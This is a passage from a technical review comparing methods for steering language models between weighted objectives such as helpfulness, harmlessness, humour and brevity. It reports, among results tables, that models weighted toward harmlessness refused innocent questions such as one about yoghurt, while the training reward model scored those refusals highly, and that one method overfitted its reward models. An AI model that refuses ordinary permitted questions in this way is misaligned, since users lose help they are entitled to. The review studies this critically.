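On Anthropic's conversations, MAESTRO's adversary matched or beat fixed concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5 for both pairs of objectives. Its advantage was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness, and larger for humour and helpfulness. Among the fixed concentrations, 5 gave the best Pareto front for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where its outcomes were bunched together and 0.5 covered a wider range.

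It is unclear why the adversary helps so much with humour. On BeaverTails, weighted scores were far lower near 50/50 than at the extremes, so the adversary moved toward the middle. A fixed concentration of 5 also favours the middle, yet it did badly on the humour pair in Anthropic's conversations. The order of training may explain the difference, since MAESTRO starts with every weighting equally likely and gradually narrows the distribution. Training a model from the start on the adversary's final distribution would show whether the gradual change matters.

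### The worst-served preference

To measure the worst case, Lee and colleagues score each setting's answers using the weights the user requested. The minimum scalarised return is the lowest of these scores across the settings, and the preference gap is the highest score minus the lowest. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

| Method | Harmless–helpful, minimum | Gap | Humour–helpful, minimum | Gap | Summaries, minimum | Gap |
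|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.161 | 1.084 | 1.110 | −0.282 | 2.153 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 2.003 | 0.665 | 1.820 | −0.184 | 2.256 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 1.245 | 0.196 | 1.347 | −0.618 | 3.139 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 2.032 | 0.349 | 2.001 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | 2.162 | −0.049 | 2.313 | −0.244 | 1.324 |

Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains its models on mixtures of the objectives before merging them. Panacea is a single model that takes the preference weights through small added sets of parameters and trains on a fixed distribution. The first two pairs of columns are for BeaverTails, where MAESTRO's minimums are well above every other method's, with standard deviations of only 0.029 and 0.036.

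The smaller gap is less clearly an advantage. A model that gives everyone the same (0.5, 0.5) compromise has a minimum of 0.5 and a gap of zero. An ideal model that chooses between a purely helpful and a purely brief answer has the same minimum and a gap of 0.5, although it serves almost everyone better. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model can achieve a small gap by ignoring the preference.

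Adding the gap to the minimum gives the maximum, which is the score for the preference a method serves best. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the maximum is 1.92 for MAESTRO, 2.33 for Rewarded Soups and 2.41 for Bone Soups. For humour and helpfulness, MAESTRO is again lowest at 2.19, compared with 2.35 for Rewarded Soups and 2.49 for Bone Soups. MAESTRO's smaller gap therefore comes partly from a lower maximum, and the users it serves less well than the other methods do are probably those who want only one objective.

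Most users still seem to gain. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the weighted score averaged over all eleven settings was 1.32 for MAESTRO and 1.12 for Bone Soups. On humour and helpfulness, it was 1.51 for MAESTRO and 1.23 for Bone Soups. This average uses the answers each user would receive.

MAESTRO has no such lead on summaries. Its minimum is below those of three other methods, its average weighted score ranks third, and its hypervolume of 1.478 is nearly equal to Bone Soups' 1.470. The two summary rewards are nearly unrelated, so one summary can often score well on both, leaving little trade-off to learn. When Lee and colleagues replaced one of the reward models with another, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every setting. Even separate models for each weighting produced only slightly different results.

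The score tables omit the separately trained models, which would provide the best available estimate of the scores achievable under each preference. The plotted fronts suggest that MAESTRO matches or exceeds those models on the assistant tasks, but the size of any shortfall at a particular setting is unclear.

### Rewards-in-Context and other scorers

Rewards-in-Context has the lowest minimum on both BeaverTails pairs, probably in part because of how it learns. It scores existing answers with reward models, writes those scores into the prompts, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Further rounds of training use the model's own high-scoring answers. When a preference is requested, a formula converts its weights into target scores.

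Gupta and colleagues found that this training spread the outcomes well early on but soon stopped improving them. MO-ODPO instead started with a narrow range of outcomes, which widened with more training.

Lee and colleagues then rescored the harmless–helpful answers with held-out reward models. MAESTRO still had the best front on both BeaverTails and Anthropic's conversations, while the front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. They suggest that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the original reward models rather than the qualities those models were meant to measure.

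The new scorers also exposed a fault in every method. On Anthropic's conversations, models with most of the weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yoghurt. The original reward model, used in training, scored these refusals highly, while the new one gave them low scores. A switch from answering to refusing could therefore look correct under the original model even when it made the answer much worse. BeaverTails mostly avoids this problem because its questions are harmful enough for refusal to be reasonable.

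These comparisons omit MO-ODPO because Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce its results. Their version's outcomes stayed bunched together even after extra training. They attribute this to training only a small set of added parameters on LLaMA-2-7B, whereas the original researchers trained all the parameters of a larger model. It is unknown whether MAESTRO would beat a working version of MO-ODPO.

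### Learning to use the weights

The wide range mentioned earlier, four to five times that of an untrained model, comes from a demanding test. Lee and colleagues trained a model on harmlessness and helpfulness, then changed only the prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness, and also tried the reverse. The model covered most of the new front, so it had learned something about following percentages that carried over to another pair of objectives. But both pairs include helpfulness, so the model could have covered part of the new range by varying a quality it had already practised. Two new objectives would be a better test.

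Training MAESTRO took 8.95 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Training a separate model for each of the eleven settings took 101.94 hours, or about 9.3 hours per model, so MAESTRO took roughly as long as one of them. The other methods took between 18.5 and 20.4 hours.

A shared model may also need a weaker KL penalty. With two objectives, each gets half the weight on average, so the same β restrains the shared part of the model's behaviour about twice as strongly as it would in a model trained on one objective. When Lee and colleagues reduced β in proportion, the fronts improved, but in the same runs they also loosened a separate limit on how far the model could move. For an ideal model, halving β also halves the range of weights over which it switches between two answers, so the better fronts could come with sharper switches.

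### Starting at 50/50 on newer models

Experiments on newer models suggest that how the weights are applied to a model may matter more than how often it trains on each weighting. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) trained four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6-27B. Their method, LambdaMix, gives each objective its own adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to a frozen model. The requested weights set the mixture of adapters used to generate each answer, and the same weights are used to score it. Training starts at 50/50 and gradually widens the range, so the model trains on balanced weights before extreme ones.

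This approach was compared, on Qwen3.5-9B, with a model that is given the objectives' weights in its prompt and was trained on the same number of answers. A "reversal" is a step where an objective's weight rises but its average score falls.

| Method | Range of helpfulness scores | Range of harmlessness scores | Reversals in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 | 5 |

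LambdaMix also had higher average scores on both objectives at 50/50, so its range did not come from worse answers there. The range depended on using the same weights to write the answers and to score them. When Karouzos and Aletras kept the mixture of adapters at 50/50 in training and varied only the scoring weights, the ranges shrank to 0.14 and 0.17. When they varied the mixture and kept the scoring weights equal, the ranges were 0.12 and 0.11.

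These results suggest that prompts are a weak way to state a preference, but the comparison doesn't include MAESTRO, whose adversary might have widened the range. LambdaMix can also stop responding to changes in the setting. On a task of rewriting comments to hide personal details, one version of Qwen3.6-27B had identical average scores at five of the eleven settings.

### What ten-point steps can miss

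All three groups tested their models at weightings ten percentage points apart and averaged the scores over many prompts. Gupta and colleagues also rounded their training weights to the same eleven values, so they never tested their model on a weight it hadn't been trained on, such as 0.78. MAESTRO draws its training weights from the whole range, including values between the tested settings, but the tests don't show whether its answers at those values are good. They also don't show where between 50% and 100% harmlessness its answer to the hunting question becomes a refusal.

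Karouzos and Aletras give an example in which a probable mistake doesn't show in the average. They asked the LambdaMix version of Qwen3.5-9B, at three settings, about manipulation techniques in marketing.

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7 | 10.6 | 7.65 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.75 |
| 100% | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.90 |

The answer written for 50/50 scores lower on both objectives than the answer written for 100% helpfulness. A user who wanted an even balance would have done better with the answer written for either extreme. Yet across all test prompts, this model's average scores moved in the requested direction at 19 of 20 steps. With only one answer per setting, chance or an error in the reward model could explain the low scores at 50/50.

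## Mixing separately trained models in the requested proportions

A preference-conditioned model has to learn what "80% helpful" means, and it can learn this badly. Developers can avoid the problem by training one expert model per objective and combining the experts arithmetically when a request arrives, instead of putting the preference weights in the prompt. A 79% mixture then always lies between the 78% and 80% mixtures. However, Lee and colleagues point out that every compromise between the experts comes from a combination rule that training never optimised.

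### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from the worry that a small change in preference can change the best model a lot. Serving everyone with separately trained models would then take practically one model per preference. Rewarded Soups trains only the experts and averages their parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces nonsense. Rame and colleagues therefore fine-tune all the experts from the same pre-trained model, which keeps their parameters close. When the experts are close, the averaged network's predictions are nearly the average of the experts' predictions, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the experts' parameters.

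The method relies on two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity, which here means that a mixture's score on each objective is at least the weighted average of the experts' scores. The second is that the mixtures trace the Pareto front.

Linear mode connectivity alone does not guarantee that users benefit from mixing. If the experts' average scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a mixture that only just meets the condition is worth 0.68 to an 80/20 user, the same as the perfectly even dial described earlier, while the first expert alone is worth 0.8. For the mixture to be worth more than that expert, the curve of outcomes has to bow well above the straight line between the experts. In a simplified case that Rame and colleagues analyse, each score falls with the square of the distance from its expert, so the 80/20 mixture averages (0.96, 0.36) and is worth 0.84.

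The stated weights may not be the best mixing proportions. Suppose each score falls as the parameters move away from its own expert, and the second score falls four times as fast as the first. The best mixture for a user who weights the two scores equally is then 20% of the first expert and 80% of the second. Developers can instead try several mixtures on held-out prompts and keep the one with the highest weighted score. In an image-captioning test, however, using the stated weights directly was close to optimal.

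Averaging can also fail completely. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give an example from attention layers, which multiply two matrices to decide how much each earlier word matters. Reversing the sign of both matrices doesn't change their product, so the model behaves the same. But if two experts differ only in these signs, a 50/50 average sets both matrices to zero and breaks the mixture, even though the experts behave identically. Starting from a shared model makes this unlikely, but Shi and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, the best model for a given weighting may not be any average of the experts.

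### Multiplying the predictions

Multi-Objective Decoding, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, leaves the experts' parameters alone. It runs every expert at each step, raises each one's probability for a candidate next word to the power of its weight, and multiplies the results:

π(word) ∝ π₁(word)^w · π₂(word)^(1 − w).

This rule follows from the earlier formula for an ideally trained model, in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. Raising two ideal experts' probabilities to the powers w and 1 − w and multiplying them adds their scores in those proportions, which gives exactly the ideal model for the weighted score. The derivation requires that the experts share a starting model and penalty strength, and that each reached its optimum. The experts must also share a token vocabulary, but they can differ in size. Running them all uses more memory and computation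 than running one averaged model.

The result is exact only for the probabilities of whole answers, but the method works one word at a time. Suppose a request weights two experts equally, and each begins with opening A half the time and opening B otherwise. After A, they agree on the rest. After B, each writes its own preferred ending 99% of the time and the other's 1% of the time. Multiplying whole-answer probabilities gives opening A 83% of the time, because no answer that starts with B is likely under both experts. Multiplying word by word gives A only 50% of the time, because the experts don't disagree until after the opening is chosen. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working word by word may lower quality.

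### A smooth mixture can still give an abrupt answer

Suppose the answer to a borderline prompt will begin with either "Sorry" or "Sure". The harmlessness expert gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.99, and the helpfulness expert gives it 0.01. Under the multiplication rule, the odds of "Sorry" are 99^(2w − 1), where w is the weight on harmlessness. The table compares this with a plain average of the two predictions and with always choosing the most likely word.

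| Weight on harmlessness | "Sorry", multiplied | "Sorry", averaged | Most likely word, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 39% | 45% | Sure |
| 49% | 48% | 49% | Sure |
| 51% | 52% | 51% | Sorry |
| 55% | 61% | 55% | Sorry |

If the model samples its words at random, moving the weight from 45% to 55% raises the chance of "Sorry" from 39% to 61%. This is the same curve as in the earlier two-answer example at β = 0.22. The curve is steeper when the experts are more confident. With probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001, the same change in weight raises the chance from 28% to 72%.

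Changing the first word can change the whole response, because both experts will probably continue "Sorry" with a refusal and "Sure" with an answer.

Shi and colleagues always chose the most likely word. With that rule, the mixed probabilities still change smoothly with the requested proportions, but the answer stays the same until two words tie and then switches at once. In this example, every user at 49% gets an answer and every user at 51% gets a refusal. Averaging parameters can cause the same sudden switch, and there is no simple formula for where it will happen.

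Such a switch between answers can be correct, and often is for an ideal model. But if the experts are imperfect, or the model chooses an early word without accounting for what follows, the switch can happen at a weighting where one answer is much worse than the other.

### Results at intermediate weights

Rame and colleagues tested eleven mixtures, in steps of ten percentage points. They used LLaMA-7B, an early open model, to summarise news and Reddit posts, answer technical questions, write film reviews and act as an assistant. On every task, the outcomes formed a smooth curve above the straight line between the experts. For the two summary tasks, they also trained separate models for a range of weightings and measured the area left between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news, the area was 0.367 for the mixtures and 0.340 for the separate models. On Reddit, it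 was 1.176 for the mixtures and 1.186 for the separate models.

Most of these objectives hardly conflict. The assistant's reward models, for example, all measure whether an answer is adequate. Rame and colleagues found that mixing worked best when the rewards were similar. When they added a detector of unsafe images to two measures of image beauty, a model trained on all three rewards beat the mixture. They suspect the detector caused this, because it tended to give higher scores to low-quality images.

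The smooth curves also average over many prompts. For one news story, about vigilante mobs in Malawi attacking suspected vampires, Rame and colleagues print the summary from each mixture. The summaries at 0% and 10% weight on faithfulness are almost identical. Those at 20%, 30% and 40% include a death toll of nine. At 50% the death toll is gone, and the mobs have "arrested and killed suspected vampires". At 90% the authorities make the arrests. This example shows that the stated facts can change between neighbouring settings while the average scores move smoothly, though one story can't show how common such changes are.

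Shi and colleagues used the same eleven weightings with LLaMA-2-7B. Multiplying the models' predictions generally gave a better front than averaging their parameters, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher with three equally weighted objectives. But it did worse than separately trained models at balancing harmlessness and humour. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that averaging two DPO-trained experts gave a worse front than training a model for each weighting, at both KL strengths they tried.

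Another experiment by Shi and colleagues combined three existing models, one trained for coding, one for safety and one for general quality.

| Model or mixture (coding/safety/general) | Coding score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| Safety model alone | 26.2 | 48.3 |
| General model alone | 27.4 | 49.4 |
| 33/33/34 | 22.0 | 55.7 |
| 57/10/33 | 35.4 | 55.0 |
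| 75/10/15 | 45.1 | 53.0 |

The equal mixture scores higher on reasoning than any of the three models in it, but lower on coding than all of them. The mixtures' coding scores are consistent with a test of 164 problems, where a four-point gap could be chance, so the evidence that the equal mixture is worse at coding than the weakest of the three is weak. The evidence is stronger that it loses most of the coding model's advantage. The three models also had different kinds of training, so the proof for ideal experts doesn't cover them.

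None of these tests measured how evenly the outcomes were spaced. Jiang and colleagues did, and their merged models had the gap ratio of 161 reported earlier.

### Training the experts on blended objectives

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, argue that experts trained on a single objective are poor ingredients for a compromise. They give an example with two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

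r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best point for r₁ is (1, 1) and the best for r₂ is (3, −1). An equal average of the two is (2, 0), but the best point for a user who weights the two rewards equally is (2, −0.6). The second reward is four times as sensitive to y as the first, so the best compromise is halfway between the experts in x but closer to the second expert in y, and no single mixing proportion gives both coordinates.

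Bone Soups instead trains each expert on a blend of the rewards. With a blend setting of 0.6, one expert maximises 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ and the other maximises 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂. Averaging the two experts equally gives about (2, −0.58), which is almost exactly the best point.

For other requests, the method finds the combination of blends that adds up to the user's weights. In general this means solving λ = B⁻¹w, where each column of the matrix B holds one expert's blend. With two objectives and a blend setting b, the coefficient on the first expert is

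λ₁ = (w − 1 + b) / (2b − 1), and λ₂ = 1 − λ₁.

At b = 0.6, a 60/40 request uses the first expert alone. An 80/20 request gives λ = (2, −1), so the method doubles the first expert's parameters and subtracts the second's. A 100/0 request gives (3, −2). The method averages the experts only for requests between 40/60 and 60/40, and extrapolates beyond the experts for all others.

Extending the example to these requests shows the cost. The table gives the shortfall in weighted reward from the best possible point.

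| Request | Single-objective experts | Blended experts, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 80/20 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 90/10 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 100/0 | 0 | 0.87 |

Blending moves the error from the middle of the range to the ends and makes the coefficients change faster. At b = 0.6, each percentage point of stated weight moves λ₁ by five points, compared with 1.7 at b = 0.8. Blended experts are closer together, which offsets much of this, but the coefficients still multiply any random training error that affects only one expert. At 100/0, independent errors of equal size in the two experts would grow by a factor of 3.6 at b = 0.6 and 1.4 at b = 0.8.

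### How Bone Soups performed

Xie and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA-2-7B at the usual eleven weightings. Spacing measures how uneven the gaps between outcomes are, and lower is better.

| Method | Helpful–harmless, hypervolume | Spacing | Helpful–humour, hypervolume | Spacing | Summaries, hypervolume | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
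| Multi-Objective Decoding | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.09 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Bone Soups | 1.24 | 0.07 | 1.24 | 0.03 | 1.12 | 0.03 |

Bone Soups has the highest hypervolume of the three on every task, but also the least even spacing. A longer front has larger gaps, but the steps on helpfulness and harmlessness probably also became less even, since the spacing figure roughly tripled while sparsity, the average squared gap, rose only from 0.24 to 0.33. The method also pushes each mixture further from the starting model, by an amount chosen on validation data. This improved the helpful–harmless front, so some of the lead may not come from blending.

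Control was good but not perfect. On helpfulness and harmlessness, Bone Soups scored 1.00 for controllability and Rewarded Soups scored 0.84. These scores appear to be the share of the 55 pairs of settings whose outcomes are in the right order, which would mean Rewarded Soups had about nine pairs in the wrong order. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in a way that the objectives in the original Rewarded Soups experiments mostly did not.

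To choose the blend setting, Xie and colleagues trained experts at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual steps and compared hypervolumes. On three question-answering tasks with a smaller model, 0.6 was best every time in these short runs, but a different setting was best on two of the tasks after full training.

| Method | Factuality–relevance | Completeness–relevance | Factuality–completeness |
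|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Bone Soups, 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Bone Soups, 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Bone Soups, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

The paper calls 0.6 the best setting for factuality and completeness, although 0.8 has the highest hypervolume in its table. Every setting beat Rewarded Soups, as did eight randomly chosen sets of blends, so blending at all matters more than the exact blend. But on factuality and completeness, the 0.6 setting put about four pairs in the wrong order, compared with one for Rewarded Soups, possibly because of larger coefficients.

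The losses at the ends of the toy example did not appear in these tasks. Extrapolated models beat the single-objective experts even on the experts' own objectives. Xie and colleagues attribute this advantage to steadier training. With factuality as the only reward, the model moved away from its starting point faster and sooner reached the limit at which training stops.

The formula for the coefficients is also essential. When Xie and colleagues used the stated weights directly as mixing proportions for the blended experts, the resulting model did worse than Rewarded Soups on factuality and completeness, and only slightly better on the other two tasks.

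### What mixing can and cannot guarantee

Mixing removes one source of instability. The model doesn't receive the preference weights as input, so it can't misread "79" or, as the DPA model may have done, overlook a minus sign. This may be why mixing methods usually keep the settings in the right order.

However, almost every request is for a weighting that no expert was trained on. Rewarded Soups trains experts only at 100/0 and 0/100, so a 50/50 request is as far as possible from a trained weighting. Bone Soups at 0.6 puts balanced requests within ten points of a trained weighting but leaves the extremes forty points away. More experts would narrow these gaps. In the captioning test, Rame and colleagues improved the Pareto front by adding a model trained at 50/50 and averaging it with the others, though this required one more training run.

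The mixing methods did worse than MAESTRO on the worst-served preferences in the assistant tasks. The tests of these methods, like those of the single trained models, could miss switches on individual prompts.

Multi-Objective Decoding makes it easy to find the weight at which an answer's opening word switches. If the first expert favours "Sorry" over "Sure" by a log-odds of a, and the second favours "Sure" by b, the two words tie when the first expert's weight is w = b/(a + b). With a = 4.6 and b = 2.0, w is about 30%. A developer can calculate this weight for each prompt by running each expert for a single word, then generate full answers on either side of it (29% and 31% in this example) and score both under the same weights. A large difference in score would mean that the switch comes at the wrong weight.

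## Guarding against the worst weighting instead of following the stated one

The methods described so far try to follow the stated weights more accurately. But users may state weights they don't quite mean, and developers may train on the preferences of people unlike their eventual users. Some researchers therefore aim for a model that does reasonably well under many weightings, including ones nobody requested. Such a model can be very stable, but it may stop responding to the weights the user asks for.

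### Training against a harder version of the data

In *Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) start from ordinary DPO, and their models don't receive preference weights. The weights affect a model only by determining which answer wins each training pair, so a model trained on one balance of objectives may poorly serve people who prefer another.

Robust training minimises the loss on the worst dataset that is still close to the real one:

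min over θ, max over P, of E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with P within distance ρ of P₀.

Here θ is the model's parameters, z is a labelled pair, ℓ is its DPO loss, and P₀ is the distribution that produced the training data. The set of allowed distributions P is called an uncertainty set, and the choice of distance measure determines which distributions it contains. Wasserstein distance measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into the other, so the set includes distributions with slightly altered examples. KL divergence measures how much the examples' frequencies differ, so the set includes only distributions that contain the original examples in new proportions.

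Searching these sets directly is impractical, so Xu and colleagues train on approximations. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) uses the loss

ℓ + ρ₀ · ‖∇ℓ‖²,

where ρ₀ sets the strength and the gradient ∇ℓ measures how fast the loss changes with the model's numerical representation of the words. KLDPO multiplies each pair's loss by a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), so pairs that the model gets wrong count more. If one pair's loss is 1 higher than another's, it counts 2.7 times as much at τ = 1 and 1.2 times as much at τ = 5.

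The WDPO and KLDPO losses don't contain the weights on the objectives, so any protection they give against a change in those weights is indirect. WDPO penalises sensitivity to the text, whereas new weights change the labels. KLDPO can emphasise existing labels but can't reverse them. If the answer with the higher weighted score is always labelled as preferred, the data never include the opposite label for a pair, even when different weights would produce it.

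Xu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that the error in estimating the robust parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs. The rate for ordinary DPO is n^(−1/2). Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust method and 4 times as much for ordinary DPO. The proof doesn't establish that the robust model serves people with different weights better.

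### Why a fixed model cannot drop suddenly

To test a change in weights, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct on labels from an equal mix of two scores. The scores came from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates many qualities separately. The pairs were honesty with complexity, helpfulness with coherence, and truthfulness with complexity. They then evaluated each model with 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100% of the weight on the first score.

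The model never receives α, the weight on the first score, so it answers the same way at every mix. If its answers average a on the first score and b on the second, its average weighted score is a straight line in α with slope a − b, as it would be for any fixed policy. Moving α by two percentage points changes the score by 0.02(a − b), however badly the model was trained, so the test can't reveal a sudden drop. The five intermediate mixes add no information beyond the two end points, except that they reduce noise if the researchers sample new answers for each one.

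In a preference-conditioned model, however, the averages a and b can change with the requested weighting. If the model switches to a bad answer at 74/26, both can fall at once.

For a fixed model, training can change only the line's slope and level. A flatter line isn't necessarily better, as the three models in this invented example show.

| Model (a, b) | Score at α = 0% | Score at 50% | Score at 100% | Slope |
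|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (0.60, 0.30) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Better on the weaker objective (0.55, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Worse on the stronger objective (0.35, 0.30) | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The third model has the flattest line, but no user would be better off with it than with either of the others.

### How large the gains were

Xu and colleagues report that the robust methods generally beat DPO when the mix changes, but they plot the gains instead of listing them. The vertical axes span about 0.18 points for the honesty and complexity pair and 0.25 for each of the other pairs. Each axis also covers the change in score across mixes, so the gains at any one mix are probably well below those figures.

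On honesty and complexity, both robust methods clearly beat DPO toward both ends of the range. Because the lines are straight, the gain at 50/50 must be the average of the gains at the two ends. The robust models therefore also beat DPO at 50/50, the mix all the models trained on, and protection against a change in weights can't explain that gain.

Overfitting may explain part of it. These models trained for four passes over the data, while DPO did best after two in the paper's separate test of general skills on the same base model. But even in that test, after two passes, KLDPO scored 0.56 on following instructions and DPO scored 0.48. Robust training may therefore improve DPO in some way unrelated to preference weights. It may also let the model move further from its starting point, which could raise the reported scores because they don't subtract a KL penalty.

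A smaller experiment came closer to the pattern the theory predicts. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on labels that weighted anger at 10% and fear at 90%. As they gave anger more weight in the evaluation, DPO's score fell substantially, while the robust models' scores stayed nearly level. The plots don't include the starting model, so we can't tell how much of this stability comes from the robust models having learned the preference for fear less strongly.

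They repeated the test with a geometric mix, r₁^α · r₂^(1−α), for which the straight-line result fails. An answer that scores 0.001 on anger and 0.9 on fear has a combined score of 0.90 when anger has no weight, 0.79 at 2% and 0.46 at 10%. So the score of a fixed set of answers can fall quickly under this rule, but it can't jump as long as every reward is positive.

### A game over weights during decoding

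Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, leave the language model unchanged and look for the worst weighting while it writes. Their method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), solves

max over π, min over w, of λ · Σ w_g V_g(π) − KL(π ‖ π₀).

π is the rule for choosing the next block of text, π₀ is the original model, and V_g(π) is the expected final reward on objective g. The constant λ works like 1/β in the earlier formula for an ideal model. The minimum covers every possible weighting, so the user doesn't state one, unlike with MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' method.

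The order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter here, because the expression is linear in w and concave in π. RMOD can therefore find the weights first. For any given weights, the best π has the familiar exponential form, and substituting it leaves a convex problem in w alone. In practice, RMOD repeats these steps until the answer is complete:

1. Sample 16 possible next blocks from the original model, each 16 tokens long in the main test.
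2. Use a small trained network to predict the final reward on every objective if the original model continued from each block.
3. Start from equal weights and repeatedly shift weight toward the objectives with low predicted rewards.
4. Add the block with the highest weighted prediction to the answer.

### The worst weighting is the least-served objective

A weighted average can't be lower than its smallest member, and putting all the weight on that member reaches it. So when every weighting is allowed,

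min over w of Σ w_g V_g = min over g of V_g.

Guarding against every possible user therefore means raising the score on whichever objective the answer serves worst. If an answer is expected to score 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on brevity, its worst-case score is 0.2, whatever the user wanted. Son and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this. At the solution, every objective that receives some weight has the same expected reward, and the others have higher ones.

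The worst-case result depends on where each reward scale starts. Adding 2 to every harmlessness score doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the answers, but under the worst-case rule it could make helpfulness the least-served objective and change which answer wins. Son and colleagues standardised the rewards in one experiment, which makes them statistically comparable but doesn't determine how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of safety.

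The practical algorithm also only approximates the game. Suppose the original model writes a helpful but unsafe block 90% of the time and a safe but unhelpful one 10% of the time, with (helpfulness, safety) scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). At λ = 5, the exact solution puts 28% of the weight on helpfulness and picks each block half the time, so both objectives average 0.5. Step 4 would instead always pick the safe block, because safety has 72% of the weight. Later blocks can compensate, since RMOD recalculates the weights for each block.

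Son and colleagues also report that a low λ keeps the weights nearly equal. In this example, however, the exact solution puts all the weight on safety whenever λ is below 2.2. The difference is probably because the updates start from equal weights and take smaller steps when λ is small, so they stop before reaching the solution. The main experiment used λ = 0.5, so RMOD may have guarded against a less severe weighting than the true worst case.

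### Results and cost

The main test used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on Anthropic's conversations. GPT-4o scored each answer separately for harmlessness and helpfulness, and a method won if the lower of its answer's two scores beat the lower of the original model's two scores. The table also gives the time each method takes to write 100 tokens.

| Method | Worst-case win rate | Seconds per 100 tokens |
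|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Same decoding, fixed equal weights | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Model trained on RMOD's answers | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| Reinforcement learning, equal weights | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| DPO, equal weights | 52.8% | 0.32 |

Fixed equal weights achieve most of RMOD's advantage over the original model. If the test used 1,024 prompts, as the paper's other tests on this dataset did, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so RMOD's 1.5-point lead over equal weights could be chance. RMOD's leads over the other decoding methods reached 20% when the original reward models scored the responses, but some of those methods aimed at a single objective. This was also an easier test because RMOD's value predictors were trained using the same reward models.

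The case for RMOD is stronger when one objective is easy to sacrifice. On UltraFeedback, with five objectives, decoding with equal weights improved the other objectives but lowered safety, while RMOD raised safety. On a third dataset, with up to ten objectives, RMOD outperformed equal weights, although both did worse as the number of objectives grew.

Solving the game adds only 4.5% to the time of decoding with fixed weights. But both methods are about ten times slower than ordinary generation because they generate and score 16 candidates for each block. Training an ordinary model on RMOD's answers avoids this slowdown and seems to keep most of the benefit.

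### What the user gives up

RMOD gives users who want 80/20, 78/22 and 20/80 weightings the same distribution of answers, so changing the preference can't change the content. Any test of stability has to rule out this behaviour, which is perfectly stable only because users can't control it.

How much score users lose under the worst-case rule depends on whether a good compromise exists. In the first invented example, the one-line answer scored (0.70, 0.80) and the full explanation (0.90, 0.20). The rule picks the one-line answer because its lower score is 0.70. If the only answers are a purely helpful one and a purely brief one, the rule does best by choosing between them with a coin flip, which averages (0.5, 0.5). The table shows how much weighted score each user loses compared with the best answer for their request.

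| Request (helpful/brief) | Loss with a good compromise | Loss without one |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 |
| 80/20 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 90/10 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 100/0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Users near the middle lose nothing, and those with strong preferences lose the most. Giving up some control may be the aim when one objective is safety, which Son and colleagues argue should never be neglected. That argument is much weaker for brevity or humour, because a user who gives either one no weight probably means it.

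### Guarding only near the stated weights

A compromise between the two approaches would protect the user only against weights close to the stated ones. Suppose a user states a weight w on the first objective and the true weight could be anywhere within δ of it. The score of an answer with rewards (a, b) is a straight line in the weight, so its lowest value in that range is at one end:

wa + (1 − w)b − δ|a − b|.

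As long as the range stays between 0 and 100%, the guard is the usual weighted score minus a penalty for imbalance. At δ = 0 it uses exactly the requested weighting, and widening the range to include every weighting gives RMOD's worst case.

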